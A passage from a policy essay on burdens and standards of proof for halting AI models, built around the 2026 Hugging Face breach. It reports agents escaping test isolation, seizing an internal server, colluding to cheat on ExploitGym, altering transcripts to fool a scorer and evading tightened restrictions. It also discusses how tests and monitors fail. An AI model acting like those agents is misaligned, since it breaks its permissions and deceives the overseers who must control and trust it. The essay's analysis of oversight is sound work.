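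Other proposals are even less clear about who must prove the case. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes Amodei's legislative outline of 30 November, which would allow the government to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safeguards. Presumably the developer would have to show that its safeguards had caught up. Amodei also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successors. Neither side would have to prove anything during that period, but Freedom Bunker reports that an agency could extend it, and the agency would probably have to justify doing so.

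| Proposal | Who must justify stopping | Who must justify restarting |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The secretary | The secretary at a renewal; unclear if the developer applies earlier |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary, to no stated standard | Not stated; in practice the developer, because orders have no end date |
| ARI's blueprint | The government, if it wants more than 72 hours | Unclear; a dispute over safeguards could keep the model off |
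| Amodei's outline | Unclear | Probably the developer |
| OpenAI's proposal | Nobody; the developer must justify passing each threshold | The developer, with no enforcer named |

Who must prove the case should depend on what the government has already proved. While an order is still provisional, the developer should not have to disprove a danger that nobody has established.

After a final order, the developer should have to prove that it has repaired the fault. If the government had to prove that the repair failed, a company could make a trivial change, claim to have fixed the fault and demand its model back. Officials would then have to prove their case again for each new version.

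The developer should have to prove only that it has fixed the fault that led to the halt. If it had to prove that the whole model was safe, a halt over one fault would turn into a licensing system for a single company, while its rivals carried on without licences. Officials who find a different danger during the halt should have to prove it as a new case. To renew the halt, they should also have to show that the model, if unrepaired, would still pose the original danger. That danger may have passed without a repair, for example because other companies have strengthened the servers that the model could once break into.

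The standard of proof matters as much as the burden. Suppose a developer has repaired its model, and the official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the repair works. Under a preponderance standard, the model returns to service no matter which side bears the burden. If the developer must provide clear and convincing evidence, the model stays off. A preponderance is probably right for most repairs, especially if the model first returns under restrictions that officials can lift gradually. A stricter standard makes sense if another failure could be irreversible, for example if the model could copy its weights to an outside server.

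A developer can't prove that a repair worked if the government's order forbids testing the model. If officials think even sealed testing is too dangerous, they should have to say what other evidence they would accept.

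## What evidence could show that an AI system is dangerous?

A model may be able to disable its monitoring without tending to do so, and a model that has done so once may not do it again. Whoever bears the burden of proof therefore needs evidence of the relevant fact, and an official has to know which of these facts her evidence supports before she orders anything.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

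Capability tests show what a system can do. Testers set it a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, and check the result. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) want developers to commit in advance to specific safeguards that apply once test results cross a threshold. They cite a Chinese government-affiliated institute that evaluated 15 code-writing models and found two to be high risk, partly because of concern about how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code. Success in a capability test proves that the system has the ability, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because a better prompt or more computing time might have changed the result. Neither result shows whether the model would use the ability unasked.

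Simulations are better evidence of a model's tendency to break its instructions. Testers put the model in an invented situation, such as working for a company that is about to replace it, and count how often it breaks its instructions. A high count proves a tendency only in situations like the simulated one, and the simulation doesn't measure how often real situations resemble it.

Incident logs record what a system did in use, and they would probably be the deciding evidence in the engineer's case. If the model could not alter them, they can prove almost beyond dispute that an event happened. They are weak evidence of how often it will recur, because a single incident may have had an unusual cause.

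Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators read it to find out why a model did something. This reasoning is a less reliable record than it once seemed, because it may leave out some of what influenced the action.

A whistleblower can report facts that aren't in any log, such as which alarms the staff ignored and who told them to. But one person can be mistaken or resentful, so officials should rarely go beyond an inspection until other evidence confirms the report.

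Harm that has already happened proves that a danger was real, but the proof comes too late for the victims and may not identify the system responsible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that policymakers should also count predictions from modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence. It concedes that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science, which is a good reason to ask how much a test result proves.

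### How much one alarm proves

Suppose one in 100 AI systems has a dangerous fault. A test flags 90 per cent of the systems with the fault and 5 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 have the fault and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe systems. So only 90 of the 585 flagged systems, about 15 per cent, are dangerous.

A second, independent test of the 585 would flag 81 of the dangerous systems and about 25 of the safe ones, so a system with two alarms has a 77 per cent chance of being dangerous. After a third alarm the chance is 98 per cent. Each alarm multiplies the odds by 18, because it is 18 times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one:

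$$\text{odds of danger after } n \text{ alarms} = \frac{1}{99} \times 18^n.$$

After one alarm from a fairly good test, the probability that the system is dangerous is therefore only 15 per cent, well below the 30 to 42 per cent that judges associate with reasonable suspicion. Two alarms raise it to roughly the level of clear and convincing evidence, and three raise it past proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Whether 15 per cent is enough to act on depends on the measure, since one that imposes little burden and can be reversed can be worthwhile at a much lower probability.

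The probability that a system is faulty after an alarm depends heavily on the starting figure. If one system in ten had the fault, a single alarm would raise the probability to 67 per cent, but if only one in 1,000 had it, the probability would still be less than 2 per cent. Nobody has a reliable starting figure for frontier models, because so few exist, and two honest officials could read the same test result very differently. An official should have to write down her starting estimate and her reasons for it, so that a judge can see how much of her conclusion comes from the test.

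The test's error rates are easier to measure. Researchers can train models to have a known fault, mix them with ordinary models and count how many of the faulty ones the test catches. But a deliberate fault may be easier to find than an accidental one, so the 90 per cent figure may be too high.

### Why several alarms may count as one

The calculation works only if the tests are independent, meaning that if the first test wrongly flags a safe system, the second is no more likely to flag that system than any other safe one. AI tests often aren't independent, because two laboratories may use the same tasks, scoring software or AI judge and therefore make the same mistakes.

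Suppose that four in five false alarms come from a defect that both tests share, so the same safe systems set off both. The second test then flags about 397 of the 495 safe systems that the first test flagged, instead of 25, and still flags 81 of the dangerous ones. After two alarms, the chance that a system is dangerous is about 17 per cent, rather than 77 per cent. An official who treated the tests as independent would think she had clear and convincing evidence when she did not have enough even for reasonable suspicion.

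Two test results can share a defect if they come from the same tasks. One example is ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software, which OpenAI was running in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI wrote that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised to help each other cheat. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, which made persistent models more likely to try forbidden methods. The same tasks would have had the same effect on another laboratory's models. Their misbehaviour would still have been real, but two such results would be weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary work than two results from different tasks.

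Agreement among many agents can mislead an official in the same way. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but roughly 95 per cent were copies of one model, and the agents read each other's messages, so their accounts are much closer to the testimony of one witness than of 700.

Passing several tests is also weaker evidence of safety when the results are not independent. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, and it passes the test described above. The chance drops to about 7 per cent. Two more passes, if independent, would bring it below 0.1 per cent. But if the dangerous systems that pass are those that recognise a test and behave well during it, they will pass every time, and the chance will stay at about 7 per cent however many tests the official orders.

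An official can reduce the risk of error by combining different kinds of evidence. A log, a laboratory result and an employee's account can each be wrong, but seldom for the same reason, so one confirmed detail from a whistleblower usually adds much more than a second run of the same test.

### Systems that recognise a test

The best recent evidence of how models behave when they know about a test comes from the Hugging Face investigation. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and in more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged.

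The agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym. They expected a scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so many looked for ways to make the transcripts appear legitimate. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained altered entries. The alterations the researchers found were all small trials and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. An official who relies on a test transcript therefore needs to know whether the system could have changed it.

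The agents expected the scorer to give no marks for a correct answer produced without doing the task, but OpenAI did not check how they had reached their answers. The agents had already worked out a way to produce such answers. If an agent had submitted one, it would have received full marks for a skill it had not shown. A regulator who set a threshold on ExploitGym scores would have to specify whether such answers count.

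Investigators' counts also depend on how they define the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to find agents with a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and it flagged at least 20 per cent. Earlier counts with looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, came to about 50 per cent. A government could cite either figure as the share of agents that "tried to deceive", and a judge who saw only one would not know how much it depended on the definition.

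The software around a model can make an even larger difference. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems it has no permission to access. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This is the developer's own preliminary result, so somebody else should repeat it. If it holds, an official should use the low rate when considering restrictions on the public product and the high rate for internal testing, where OpenAI had removed those protections.

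### Why intention and concealment are hard to prove

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act when a model conceals an intention or pursues a goal that nobody intended. Courts routinely infer people's intentions from their conduct, drawing on long experience of why people do things, but nobody has comparable experience with AI models.

The accounts of the Hugging Face breach disagree about motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want information about how the scorer worked. They used an AI model to classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour. It listed information about the scorer or access to it as a reason for 97 of them, and solutions or other agents' transcripts for 89. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications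 carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The danger to Hugging Face was the same under every account, but if a law had required the government to prove the agents' goal, the government might have proved the wrong one in July and had to start again in August.

Proving concealment also requires showing whom the system tried to deceive. In the written reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents always aimed to fool the automated scorer, not a human, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not a monitoring mechanism. OpenAI also wrote that no attempt it had observed to alter these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts that the researchers read. OpenAI and the researchers may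 have been describing different runs or different logs, but an official would have to find out whether they were before she could prove concealment.

A statute could avoid most of these disputes by naming facts that an investigator can observe:

- The system reached a computer or account outside the list that its operator had approved.
- It used a password or access key that nobody had given it.
- It deleted or changed a record without permission.
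- Its own log shows one command, while a second log that it could not reach shows another.
- It continued an activity after an instruction to stop.

The fourth replaces proof of concealment and requires developers to keep a second log, while the others replace proof of intent. An official can prove each of them without explaining the model's intent, and the developer can disprove them with its own records.

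Such a list would catch some harmless accidents, such as a badly configured backup program deleting a log. The law should treat the listed facts as grounds for an inspection, but require evidence of serious possible harm before a restriction or halt. The list would also miss a model that stays within its permissions while misleading its users. Testers could check for this by comparing what the model tells a user with what it did, since a mismatch is still easier to prove than an intention. Motive can still help predict what the model may do next, but the government should not lose a case because it guessed the motive wrong.

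### What officials could have done about the Hugging Face breach

The breach is a good test of the whole scale, because the public and OpenAI knew very different things at the same time.

| Date | What the public knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face, but nobody could say whose | Its agents had taken over an internal server in late June; it had not connected this with Hugging Face |
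| 20 July | Nothing more | Its agents had probably carried out the attack |
| 26 August | The findings of two detailed reports | The same, plus details that it had removed from the independent report |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several of its services' credentials. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had powered the attacking agents, and it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. There was strong evidence of harm, but it did not implicate any particular developer. Without suspecting any of them, an official could have asked every frontier developer to preserve its logs and report any contact between its agents and Hugging Face that week, but she could not have justified an inspection aimed at OpenAI.

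An official with access to OpenAI's internal files could have done much more. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

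By 5 July those files supported more than reasonable suspicion. OpenAI's own staff had established that agents were getting past their restrictions, so an official would have had reasonable grounds to order a narrow restriction that barred further cyber tests of these models until an outsider had checked the isolation. That would have delayed some research without affecting any customers. It might not have prevented the attack, because the agents got out through a different flaw that nobody knew about, and an inspector could also have approved the restart. But OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

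Officials can use such evidence only if they receive it. Zhang and colleagues compare reporting deadlines, including 72 hours for safety incidents under New York's RAISE Act, which was not yet in force, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches under the EU's voluntary code of practice. Counted from 5 July, these deadlines would have fallen on 8 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. But it is unclear whether either rule would have covered a takeover of the developer's own server that had not yet hurt anyone outside.

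On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could report only that an AI agent was responsible. That day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. When it contacted Hugging Face, it learned that the company had already replaced two of those credentials (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had collected this evidence separately, so the match was much stronger evidence than two findings from one team would have been. It gave reasonable grounds to believe that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and probably established this by a preponderance of the evidence.

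The danger was also continuing. On 19 July agents gained further control of OpenAI's own systems, even though staff had tightened the restrictions two weeks earlier. Together these facts would have supported a provisional halt of the internal research model behind most of the attack. A halt would have caused little disruption, because only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July but did not end all training and use of the model until 25 July, and it found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. An order could have brought most of these steps forward by several days.

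The FRONTIER Act might not have allowed that order, because the facts of 20 July showed a serious break-in but not a risk of disaster on the scale the bill requires.

The evidence did not justify halting GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model that powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It had run with fewer safeguards than customers get. An official could have barred OpenAI from running it with reduced safeguards outside a properly sealed environment, without interrupting service to hospitals and companies.

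By 26 August the two reports had established what happened about as firmly as any court would require, but they gave much weaker evidence of what a government would need to show to justify a lasting halt. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not cover whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI examined the last question itself and found that attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more common during one training run. Neither report includes independent confirmation of this finding.

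OpenAI had also locked the research model away by then. An official could reasonably have ordered the company to keep it locked away until outside assessors had tested stronger isolation. That would have been milder than a permanent ban and probably enough. She would also have had good reason to inspect other models, because on 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain control of the internal server. That is enough for reasonable suspicion about related models, but it does not prove that each of them is dangerous.

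### Evidence that the developer cannot see

Some of the most important evidence may be secret, and the FRONTIER Act has no special rule for using it at a hearing.

US courts require only partial disclosure. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and the president ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it, but had no right to see the classified evidence. This gives a company little help if nearly all the evidence is classified.

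Britain's highest court went further in a 2009 case on control orders, *AF (No 3)*. In such cases, a security-cleared lawyer examines the secret evidence on the suspect's behalf. The judges ruled that the suspect must still learn enough about the allegations to give that lawyer useful instructions, however sensitive the rest is.

An AI law should adopt the British rule for any order that lasts beyond the initial emergency. Developers need to know the substance of an allegation because they are often the only people who can spot a technical mistake in it. In June, Anthropic could compare its model with others because it knew what its model had been asked to do in the jailbreak. If officials had kept that secret, nobody outside government could have made the comparison.

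A laboratory can often reproduce secret evidence about a model, which also gives it an advantage over secret evidence about a person. If a spy reports that a certain technique defeats a model's safeguards, testers can try the technique and give the developer their results without revealing who supplied it. The law could let officials use secret evidence alone for an inspection or a halt of a few days, after a judge has read the full file in private. For a longer halt, officials should have to reproduce the danger or disclose enough for the developer to answer. No laboratory can test a report about a foreign group's plans, so a judge should give such a report less weight than evidence that the developer has had a chance to challenge.

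Officials have good reason to keep instructions for an attack from the public, but hardly any reason to keep them from the company that has to repair the model.

### Who should assess the evidence?

Most judges and officials cannot interpret a thousand transcripts, so they will depend on technical assessors. The Hugging Face investigation is an encouraging precedent in some ways. OpenAI invited outsiders in while its own inquiry was under way, brought them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. The outsiders refused payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

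But OpenAI also decided which dates and questions the investigators could cover, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. Wijk and colleagues write that they stand by their conclusions, but that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting. An assessor whose access depends on a company's goodwill will always have this worry. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, suggested that after sufficiently severe incidents, the law should force companies to give investigators the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have.

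The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that took them some time to notice. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and another copy of the model, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

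These problems suggest that the regulator should choose and pay the assessor and set the questions, including whether the behaviour is likely to recur. The assessor should select the transcripts, compare them with logs that the model could not access, and give the regulator a complete report. The developer could ask to have trade secrets removed, but only from the public version. Any AI system the assessor uses should come from a different developer, and people should check a random sample of its work. Two AI systems may still miss the same problems, so having people check a large sample matters more than getting a second AI opinion.

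Assessors will also need time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, but says a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. An official could use the first inquiry to decide whether to confirm a provisional order, and the full investigation to help decide on a lasting halt.

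Assessors should report how often their tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and which questions they could not answer. An official, not the assessors, should decide whether a model is "too dangerous" to run, because that also depends on the losses a halt would cause and how much risk the public should bear. A judge has to be able to review the official's decision.
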